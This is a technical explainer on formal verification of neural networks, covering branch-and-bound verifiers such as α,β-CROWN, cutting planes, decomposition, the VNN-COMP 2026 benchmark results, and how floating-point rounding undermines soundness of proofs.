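*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an extended version of an earlier paper, showed that the problem is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. The network needs 2n + m ReLUs to encode a formula with n variables and m clauses. Another construction uses only one negative value, one positive value and zero for its weights and biases. In the single-layer construction, each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the problem is to decide whether the output can reach a threshold. This has the same form as an ℓ∞ robustness question with a centre of ½ and a radius of ½, so restricting the problem to robustness doesn't make it easier.

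This is a worst-case result. It rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network, unless P = NP, but it doesn't show that any particular network is slow to verify. The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, and there is no reason to expect training on photographs to produce one, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that trained networks are easy to verify. It also doesn't give a size above which verification becomes infeasible, and a single-layer network can be much harder to verify than a far larger one.

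The theorem also suggests that a successful attack is easier to check than a proof of robustness. An adversarial image is a short proof that the network is fragile, and running the network once on that image is enough to check it. No known type of robustness proof is always short, and a proof by cases may have to list every case.

### One split, worked in full

Consider a function with two ReLUs:

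f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1

The task is to prove that f is always positive. This is true, because f equals 0.2 up to x = 0, rises to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and stays there. A verifier that relies on linear bounds can't prove it. The input of ReLU(x) ranges from −1 to 1 and that of ReLU(x − 0.5) from −1.5 to 0.5, so both neurons are unstable.

To bound f from below, the verifier needs a lower line for ReLU(x), which is αx, and an upper line for ReLU(x − 0.5), because f subtracts it. The formula for the upper line gives 0.25(x + 1). Together:

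f(x) ≥ αx − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.2 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.05

The best choice is α = 0.25, which cancels x and gives a lower bound of −0.05, compared with −0.3 for α = 0 and −0.8 for α = 1. A linear program over the two triangles also gives −0.05, so the example has reached the convex relaxation barrier and the answer is "unknown".

Now split on the sign of x − 0.5:

- If x ≤ 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is off. Then f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.2, which is at least 0.2.
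- If x ≥ 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is on and outputs x − 0.5. ReLU(x) is on too, because x is positive. Then f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7.

The two cases cover every input and f is positive in both, which completes the proof. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the problem, splits it if the bound isn't good enough, and repeats this on each part. It stops when every remaining case has a positive lower bound or when it finds a real counterexample. Both α,β-CROWN and Marabou work this way, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025).

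### How many cases there can be

With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns. Li and colleagues give a worst case that is exponential in the total number of neurons for all the main families of complete verifiers, but stable neurons add no choices, so the exponent that matters in practice is k. Fifty unstable neurons have up to about 10¹⁵ patterns, which would take 36 years to check at a million per second. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) mentions a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons among some 6,200, and even 800 can have up to 2⁸⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 241 digits.

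Verifiers can still answer such questions because they rarely need to examine patterns one at a time. If the bound becomes positive after m splits, the verifier can skip all 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ patterns below that point. Some patterns are also impossible. In the example, ReLU(x) can't be off while ReLU(x − 0.5) is on, since x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. That leaves three of the four patterns, and one split was enough to check them all.

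The radius has a direct effect on k. Take a neuron in the first layer with weights w and an input of z₀ on the original photograph. Within an ℓ∞ radius of ε, its input ranges over z₀ ± ε‖w‖₁, so (ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values) it is unstable exactly when

|z₀| < ε‖w‖₁

No neuron is unstable at a radius of zero, and increasing ε can only add unstable neurons. Training affects both sides of the inequality, since it can move z₀ away from zero or make the weights smaller. Depth also increases k, because loose limits in later layers make some stable neurons look unstable.

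Parameter count has little to do with it, because a layer with most of the parameters can have very few neurons, as in VGG-16.

### Making the search cheaper

The total running time is the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. Reluplex, a 2017 SMT solver by Katz and colleagues, reduced the number of cases. SMT solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. Reluplex let the linear solver violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repaired one neuron at a time, and split a neuron only if it needed repair repeatedly, instead of splitting every ReLU at the start. This made it possible to move up to the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks.

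Mixed-integer programming hands the search to general-purpose optimisation software. The encoding, as Sälzer and Lange describe it, gives each ReLU with input z and output y a helper value s and a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

z = y − s, 0 ≤ y ≤ M⁺(1 − δ), 0 ≤ s ≤ M⁻δ

Here −M⁻ and M⁺ are limits on z. If δ = 0, then s = 0 and y = z, so the neuron is on. If δ = 1, then y = 0 and the neuron is off. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again, if the limits come from bound propagation. Better limits therefore shrink the triangles and also remove the switches of stable neurons. Salman and colleagues tested an exact solver of this type, which beat the best single-neuron relaxation by 27 percentage points on one MNIST network.

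The weakness of both approaches is that they take a long time on each case. Zhou and colleagues tightened neuron limits with a leading commercial linear solver and with a specialised GPU procedure, and compared the two. Even when capped at ten steps, the commercial solver took 2.47 seconds per round, while the GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds and reached similar accuracy.

β-CROWN cuts this cost by replacing the linear solver with bound propagation. Suppose a case requires z ≥ 0 for some neuron. For any β ≥ 0, the quantity margin − βz is never above the margin within that case, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the margin. The verifier adjusts β by gradient steps, as it does with the slopes α, and processes large batches of cases together on a GPU. On one set of questions about CIFAR ResNets, 72 at most of which can be true, β-CROWN proved 60 in an average of 9 seconds. Marabou,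 the successor to Reluplex, had proved 39 in a past competition, taking 40 seconds on average. The hardware differed, which may explain part of the gap.

Cutting planes further reduce the number of cases. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but that excludes some impossible points that the relaxation allows. In the worked example, ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5 × ReLU(x) holds for every x between −1 and 1. Adding it gives f ≥ 0.5 × ReLU(x) + 0.2 ≥ 0.2, so the proof needs no split. GCP-CROWN gets such inequalities from a mixed-integer solver and uses them during bound propagation. BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already closed, so it doesn't need the slow external solver.

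The table shows the share of questions that successive methods proved in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The last column gives the largest share that any verifier could prove.

| Networks | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR, larger convolutional | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
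| CIFAR, oval22 benchmark | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | – | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | – | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

Cutting planes added almost 17 percentage points on oval22 but only 1 to 1.5 points on the much larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. For the small MNIST network, the search is practically finished. For the larger CIFAR network in the second row, all the improvements together raised the share by 4.5 points, and 13.5 points remain undecided.

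NeuralSAT uses conflict learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When the solver finds that a combination of on/off choices is impossible or certain to contain no counterexample, it records that combination as a conflict and never tries it again. Short conflicts are far more valuable because a conflict between two neurons rules out a quarter of all patterns, while one among 20 rules out about one in a million. Within a single search tree, a conflict that lists every choice leading to a closed case saves no work, because the search won't return to that case.

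It is hard to tell how much of NeuralSAT's performance comes from conflict learning. In the experiments in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025), NeuralSAT proved 14 of 140 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 11. Both tools ran out of memory on most of the networks, so this small difference can't be credited to conflict learning.

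Clip-and-Verify (2025) addresses a weakness in how verifiers bound each case. A split gives information about the whole network, but recomputing every hidden neuron's limits takes too long, so existing tools mostly keep the limits they computed at the start. In the worked example, if the verifier splits on the sign of x but keeps the other neuron's old limits of −1.5 and 0.5, the lower bound stays at −0.05 in both cases. If the verifier first shrinks the input range to match each case, both lower bounds become positive. For x ≤ 0, the other neuron is always off and f = 0.2. For x ≥ 0, its limits become −0.5 and 0.5, its upper line becomes 0.5x, and f is at least 0.5x + 0.2.

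Zhou and colleagues do this in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of possible inputs, then updates all the neuron limits using linear expressions the verifier has already stored. For the network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case instead of 10. Complete clipping applies the constraints to each selected neuron separately, which gives tighter limits but takes longer. On a benchmark of neural controllers, it cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but total time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of cases, but the extra work on each one raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

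The order in which the verifier checks cases also matters. Oliva, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, starts with the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, based on each case's depth in the tree and how far its bound falls below zero. On a set of 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. This mainly helps when the network is not robust, because one counterexample ends the search. If the network is robust, the verifier has to close every case, whatever the order.

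### Making the problem smaller

Network abstraction replaces the network with a smaller one that is easier to verify and never overstates the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 − v₁ − v₂, where v₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), v₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), and both inputs lie between 0 and 0.3. Abstraction can merge the two neurons into v = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂), which is never smaller than v₁ or v₂, so 3 − 2v is never above the true margin. Its lowest value is 0.6, which proves the property with one neuron instead of two. If the inputs can go up to 0.4, the lowest value of 3 − 2v is −0.2, although the true margin never falls below 0.6. The verifier then has to refine the abstraction by separating the merged neurons.

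Abstraction stops helping when refinement restores most of the original network. It also adds a step that could be wrong. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues point out that verifiers which produce checkable proofs haven't supported abstraction. They propose proving separately that the abstract network is correct and that the abstraction is sound.

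Assume-guarantee decomposition cuts the network into consecutive parts. The verifier proves that the outputs of one part stay within a box, which then serves as the input range for the next part. If 30 unstable neurons divide evenly into three parts, a search through each part covers at most 1,024 patterns, compared with about a billion for the whole network. Memory use also falls because the verifier handles only one part at a time. However, the verifier must bound many values at each cut instead of a single margin.

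The box has to be tight enough to be useful. CoVeNN, the tool by Duong and colleagues, starts with a loose box that is certainly valid and searches for the most extreme outputs the part actually produces. It then picks a box in between and tries to prove that it is valid. If the proof falls short by some amount, CoVeNN widens the box by that amount, which makes it valid. In their small example, the first box allowed two neurons to range over ±5 and ±10, while the outputs they found stayed within ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN tried ±3 and ±5, and the verifier could prove only ±4 and ±7, but this was enough to establish the final property.

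With a 24 GB GPU and an hour per problem, CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties. Without refining the boxes, it proved 45. The largest network had 110 convolutional layers and about a million neurons, though only 706,000 parameters, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties. Neither NeuralSAT nor α,β-CROWN proved any of them on its own.

These results mainly show that decomposition overcomes a memory limit. A box discards the relations between the values at the cut, which is the same loss that makes interval bounds loose. At least one tool proved 98 of the problems, but none solved the other 42. On the deepest image-reconstruction network, CoVeNN was still refining its boxes when time ran out on 15 of 20 problems. CoVeNN can't report a counterexample, so its only possible answers are "proved" and "unknown".

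Reusing conflicts helps if someone asks several related questions about one network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store conflicts from one run and load them into the next. This is sound if the new question allows no inputs or bad outputs that the old one didn't. For example, a combination that is impossible for a radius of 0.05 is also impossible for 0.03 around the same image, but one that is impossible for 0.03 may be possible for 0.05.

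They tried this in Marabou by searching for the largest radius at which an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons is robust. Average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. For a spacecraft-docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly divides the input range, the speedup was 1.92 times. The method helped much less with finding a smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images led to conflicts that the verifier could reuse, and on those the final sets averaged 844 pixels instead of 849. Conflicts generally don't carry over from one photograph to the next, because neither perturbation set contains the other. The method therefore can't speed up the usual measurement of certified accuracy at a single radius.

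The verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving the range of an input narrows the limits of every neuron that depends on it, so many neurons may become stable at once. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving every range once produces 32 boxes. Clip-and-Verify used input splitting to prove a stability property of a small drone's controller. The proof took 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases with complete clipping, but α,β-CROWN without clipping hadn't finished after three days.

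For a full photograph, halving one range leaves 150,527 others unchanged, and halving every range once would produce more than 10^45,000 boxes. Input splitting is still an option for a large classifier when only a few inputs vary. In the single-pixel cases of the VGG-16 benchmark, three values vary, so halving each range once produces eight boxes.

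## How is scalability measured, and what have the measurements shown?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties it was given for VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters. In the same competition, it left 77 of 200 properties undecided for vision transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller. Parameter count alone would have wrongly predicted that the VGG-16 problem was harder.

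Researchers measure scalability in four main ways: the largest network a tool has handled, the number of questions it answers within a time limit, a plot of its running times, and certified accuracy. All four depend on the choice of questions as well as on the tool. This is easy to see in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, because its organisers publish the questions, time limits and results for every tool.

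### The rules of the competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. In a typical image benchmark, the property in each instance is that a classifier is robust at one test image and one radius. The 2026 rules were the same as those Kaulen and colleagues set out for 2025, except that counterexamples were checked more strictly.

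The organisers run all the tools themselves on Amazon cloud machines. Each team chooses one of three equally priced machines. One has 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU, and the other two have GPUs with 16 GB and 24 GB of memory. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the 24 GB GPU. Dense coefficient matrices for a single early layer of ResNet-50 would need about ten times that much memory, so a tool that runs out of memory in the competition might succeed on a larger machine.

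Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. A benchmark with many images can therefore give each one only a short time. The limit allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Despite the limit, two benchmarks in 2026 list totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is "robust" or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. Speed earns no bonus. Guessing "robust" on an undecided instance gains points on average only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. On a benchmark of small sentence classifiers in 2026, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points.

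The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. This gives every benchmark equal weight, but a tool can score 100 without solving every instance. On one 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN scored 100 after solving 38 of 60 instances.

Participants also help choose the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the rest of the scored benchmarks go into an extended track. The α,β-CROWN team, which develops the leading tool, proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, which are among the hardest image problems in the competition. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it means the team helped choose the problems on which its own tool is scored.

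### The 2026 results

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks, each ordered by the size of its largest network. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The traffic-sign networks are binary, meaning most or all of their weights are −1 or 1. The small fully connected classifiers label digits, house numbers and CIFAR images. The last row covers a flight controller combined with a model of a small drone, and the property concerns its stability. The time limits are averages per instance.

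| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counter-examples | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-input lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
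| Binary traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small fully connected classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Across the 24 benchmarks of the regular track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions correctly, or 94%. Six benchmarks, all made up of image classifiers, account for 199 of the other 209. Five of these are in the table, and the sixth contains networks with certified training. The concentration is partly due to the proposers of several of these benchmarks, who deliberately picked hard instances. Even so, most of the questions the best verifier couldn't answer in 2026 concerned image classifiers with fewer than four million parameters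 or, for the transformers, fewer than 80,000.

### Why parameter count gives the wrong order

The lattice networks are easy to verify despite their size because they have only two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and a verifier can split those ranges. Halving both ranges ten times divides the input space into about a million squares with sides of 0.004, and few neurons are likely to be unstable within a square that small. The verifier can stop splitting much earlier wherever the bounds are already good enough. Splitting doesn't help with a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 inputs, just as it doesn't help with full photographs.

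The drone controller is an even clearer example. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the controller's 68 provable properties, but it proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 500,000 times as many parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PyRAT had 20 minutes for each VGG-16 instance and only 27 seconds for each controller instance. The properties also differ in kind, since the controller's property covers a ring-shaped region of possible flight states, while an image property covers the neighbourhood of a single picture.

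Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ in difficulty. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is on and causes no error. Since

z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

a programmer can replace it with two neurons that are both unstable. The network's answers stay the same, but the verifier now has two undecided neurons instead of none. A tool called Relusplitter makes existing networks harder in this general way, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones, and one of the competition's benchmarks consists of its output together with the original networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, while a simple tool that doesn't split cases solved 52.

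The type of operation also affects how hard a network is to verify. An ordinary ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights, but a transformer also multiplies values by each other, and both may change with the image. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest convex lower bound on their product is −1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. For a ReLU with an input in the same range, the gap is at most 0.5. Splitting also helps less with products, because one split makes a ReLU exact, whereas halving the range of x only reduces the error in the product. According to Ladner and colleagues, the transformer benchmark's creators made its networks shallow and narrow and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one because transformers are so difficult to verify. These two- and three-layer networks still produced the most undecided instances of any benchmark in 2026.

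Problems designed to be hard in theory can be easy in practice. One benchmark converts random logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables into ReLU networks, using a construction much like the one in the proof that verifying such networks is NP-hard. Four tools answered all 100 questions correctly. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result, which concerns only the worst case.

### What the VGG-16 result covers

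VGG-16 is the obvious example to cite for the claim that verification has reached industrial size. Four tools proved properties of it in 2026: α,β-CROWN proved 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. These tools can therefore run on a network of this size and return answers within 20 minutes.

How useful the answers are depends on how many input values may change and by how much. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 tasks, so its proofs cover the benchmark's whole range, which includes changes to a single pixel, to random selections of pixels, and to all 150,528 input values. However, the benchmark's description gives neither the radius nor the number of tasks of each type, so it is unclear whether any proof covers a radius as large as the 4/255 in the retriever problem.

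In the single-pixel tasks, only a small part of the network is affected at first. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each three pixels wide and three high, so a pixel away from the edge affects nine positions per filter, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others have fixed values, so the verifier doesn't need to bound them. The affected area widens in later layers, but the verifier starts with a problem about the size of a small network.

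The radius matters even more, because a developer can raise the "largest network verified" as far as memory allows by shrinking it. For almost any image, there is a radius so small that no ReLU switches on or off. (The pooling layers of VGG-16, which pass on the largest of four values, likewise keep selecting the same one.) Within that radius, the network is a single linear function and the linear bounds are exact. If the network labels the image correctly with a positive margin, one backward pass proves that it is robust, however many layers it has.

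The main weakness of claims about the largest network verified is that they leave out the radius, the number of inputs that vary and how the network was trained, each of which can matter more than size. A proof at an ℓ∞ radius below 1/255, such as the 1/500 in one of the GPUPoly tests, is mathematically valid but of little use for altered photographs.

The benchmark is also too small to measure how robust VGG-16 is in general, because eighteen selected tasks can't give a certified accuracy. Running the same verification on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 694 days on one of the competition's machines if every image used its full 20 minutes.

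### What a count of solved instances hides

The simplest summary of a benchmark is the share of instances solved within the time limit, but this counts proofs and counterexamples together. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the traffic-sign instances, but all 36 answers were counterexamples. No tool proved that any of these classifiers was robust at any of the tested images and radii. In a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, the networks have 1.2 million inputs, eight times as many as an ImageNet photograph, and four tools solved all six instances, again only with counterexamples. This is evidence that attacks scale to inputs of that size, but it isn't evidence about whether proofs do.

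SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition, first runs a gradient attack and then tries linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits a problem into cases. On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved none of the instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a GPU and might have proved some of the ResNet instances on a faster machine. On a malware benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish a sophisticated verifier from a basic one.

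The percentages for image classifiers also depend on which images were removed before testing. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that plain CROWN could already prove, and kept a small share with known adversarial examples. For the transformers, it removed both the easily proved images and those on which an attack had succeeded. The 63.5% of CIFAR-100 instances that α,β-CROWN proved is therefore a share of the filtered set, not a certified accuracy. Suppose CROWN can prove 500 of 1,000 correctly labelled images and a stronger verifier proves those and 63.5% of the rest. The stronger verifier would prove about 82% of all the images, but its competition score would be 63.5%.

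The benchmark of networks with certified training shows how the choice of questions affects a verifier's score. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It solved 95% of them. He then selected 60 questions across four levels of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these, with an average limit of six minutes. The networks and the verifier were essentially the same, so most of the drop comes from the choice of questions and the shorter time limit.

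A correct answer in the competition isn't always backed by a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near those that give the most extreme outputs, and answers "robust" if all the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. It got all 32 lattice instances right because they have only two inputs, which are easy to search thoroughly, and it received the same score as tools that had proved their answers.

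More seriously, the transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, as Ladner and colleagues warn. The filtering had removed almost every instance with an adversarial example, and no tool found one in the competition, so any program that always returned "robust" would have received full marks. The tool ACT returned "robust" on all 200 instances and scored 100, ahead of α,β-CROWN, which had 123 correct answers. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, so its perfect result on the harder transformers is surprising and, without independent confirmation, isn't good evidence that the benchmark has been solved.

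### Run-time plots and time limits

Researchers often compare verifiers with a cactus plot. They sort each tool's solved instances from fastest to slowest and plot the time taken for each. A curve that extends further to the right means the tool solved more instances, and a lower curve means it was faster. Unlike a single percentage, the plot also shows how many instances each tool would have solved under any shorter time limit.

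A tool's curve doesn't show which instances it solved, so two tools with identical curves might have solved completely different ones. The mix of instances also affects the shape of the curve. The sentence classifiers, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each, account for 1,080 of the 3,618 instances in the 2026 competition. They supply up to 30% of the points on a plot of all instances, so a tool can look fast on such a plot without being fast on any image classifier.

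Verification times for individual instances vary widely even among the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which are all the same size. On one instance, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.37. On another, nnenum took 61.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took only 2.26. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of neurons explains the difference, and someone who compared the tools only on the first instance would have chosen the slower one for the second.

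Most curves rise steeply at the right-hand end. Branch and bound can double the number of cases with each additional level of splitting, so if every case takes about the same time, doubling the time limit may allow only one more level. Increasing the limit from 100 seconds to an hour would then allow about five more levels. Longer runs alone may therefore not resolve many of the 40 undecided CIFAR-100 instances, although better bounds could resolve some of them immediately.

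The choice of time limit also affects which tool wins. If one verifier solves every instance in 110 seconds each and another solves only half of them, in 10 seconds each, the second wins under a 100-second limit but loses under a 120-second one. The competition needs a limit to control its costs, but users with a single safety-critical network may be willing to wait for days.

### Certified accuracy depends on the verifier

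Certified accuracy avoids the filtering problem because researchers compute it over a whole test set or a random sample of it. But an undecided image counts the same as an image with a known adversarial example, so a weak verifier lowers the score of a robust network.

Kaulen's 60,000 questions include tests of two CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255. The networks have the same seven-layer design, but one is wider than the other.

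| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column counts every image that timed out as robust and adds it to the proved images. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but the true share of robust and correctly labelled images lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust, although the experiment does show that it is harder to verify.

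Across all six networks, 2,994 questions reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing time in total. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on certified training, because a better network has limited practical value if nobody can establish its guarantees in a reasonable amount of computing time. These networks classify images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and each question would take more computing time with the larger ImageNet photographs.

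Readers also can't tell the radius from a certified accuracy unless the researcher states it. At 8/255, the standard-width design reached 35.49%, with only 1.34% of questions timed out. Certified accuracy was much lower than at the smaller radius, but fewer questions were left undecided. Kaulen trained a separate network for each radius, so training may explain much of the difference. Even so, a low certified accuracy does not necessarily mean the verifier failed, because a perfect verifier could have added at most 1.34 percentage points here.

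### Is one verifier the best?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 27 of the 30 benchmarks. But König, Bosman and colleagues at Leiden University compared several verifiers on 79 networks in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024) and found that none was best on every instance. A combination of verifiers could therefore do better than any one alone.

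The two findings are compatible. Competition teams can tune their settings for each benchmark, whereas the Leiden researchers took the position of a user who hasn't tuned the tools for the network being verified. Competition scores also add up results from many instances, so the tool with the highest total can still lose on individual ones, as α,β-CROWN did against nnenum on the ACAS Xu instance above. Someone choosing a verifier for a new classifier should therefore try more than one. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions, which would bring the scores closer to what an ordinary user can expect.

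### The trend since 2021

α,β-CROWN has won every year since its first victory in 2021, when VNN-COMP (2021) gave it the award for the highest overall score and the prize for a category of CIFAR-10 ResNets. The competition has grown around it. Seven tools took part in the final evaluation in 2025 and 13 in 2026, while the number of scored benchmarks rose from 25 to 30. The 2026 report again attributes the best results to linear bounds on GPUs combined with branch and bound, so the basic approach has remained on top throughout.

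Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool of 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines mostly established techniques and finished within 3% of α,β-CROWN's total. On the image classifiers, the two tools produced nearly the same number of proofs, with 125 for Vibecheck and 127 for α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, and 139 each on TinyImageNet. Because the tools share their main methods, this suggests that the methods limit the results here more than code quality does.

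There is less evidence that tools have scaled to larger networks. VGG-16 entered the competition in 2022 and was still the largest network in the 2026 report's list of benchmark sizes. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also dates from 2022 and has since shrunk, because the α,β-CROWN team kept only two medium-sized networks of the original four. Image classifiers used in industry have become much larger over the same period. Tools can now answer a larger number of difficult questions about networks of roughly the same size, and α,β-CROWN solves every instance on 19 of the 30 benchmarks.

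The scores don't directly show the rate of improvement because they are relative to each year's best tool. A score of 100 in 2021 may stand for a very different ability from a score of 100 in 2026. Time limits and machines have also changed, and the VNN-COMP organisers ask benchmark proposers to generate instances from a random seed, so the images can change too. In its developers' 2025 experiments, the version of α,β-CROWN with Clip-and-Verify proved 65.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 72.0% of the TinyImageNet instances. The 2026 competition version proved 63.5% and 69.5% respectively. The test conditions may have differed, so these small drops don't show that the tool became worse, but they give no sign of rapid progress on these ResNets either. The organisers are considering benchmarks designed for comparisons between years.

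## Does a proof about a network hold for the software that runs it?

The proofs counted in the competition are about a mathematical function computed with exact real numbers, but a deployed classifier is a program that rounds almost every number it computes. A proof holds for this program only if rounding can't change the label, and most verifiers don't prove that.

### Why the order of addition matters

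Neural network software typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, neighbouring numbers in this format are at least 2 apart, so the format has no way to store 16,777,217. Take the three numbers 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, whose exact sum is 1:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

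In the first line, the addition in brackets rounds back to 16,777,216, so the 1 is lost. With 64-bit numbers, this happens only from 2⁵³ upwards. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google for AI hardware, it already happens at 256.

Every neuron computes a sum, and a graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units. The split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. If swapping the two sides of an addition doesn't count as a different way, there are three ways to add three numbers and more than 34 million ways to add ten.

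Longer sums also leave more room for error. If a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case error is

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

A neuron in the first layer of VGG-16 adds 27 products and a bias, so the rounding error is at most 0.00016% of the sum of their absolute values. A neuron in the largest fully connected layer adds 25,088 products and a bias, which raises the limit to 0.15%. Actual errors are usually far smaller because upward and downward rounding partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

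### Soundness in theory and in practice

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up (outward rounding), so that the limits always contain the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness and proves that it does not guarantee practical soundness, which requires the limits to contain every output the deployed program can produce.

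Their argument uses only a sum of constants. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. A verifier that adds in this order never has to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 512. If the deployed program starts with 2²⁴ instead, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same problem, because their linear expressions reduce to interval arithmetic when all the inputs are constants. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, since it also gives 512.

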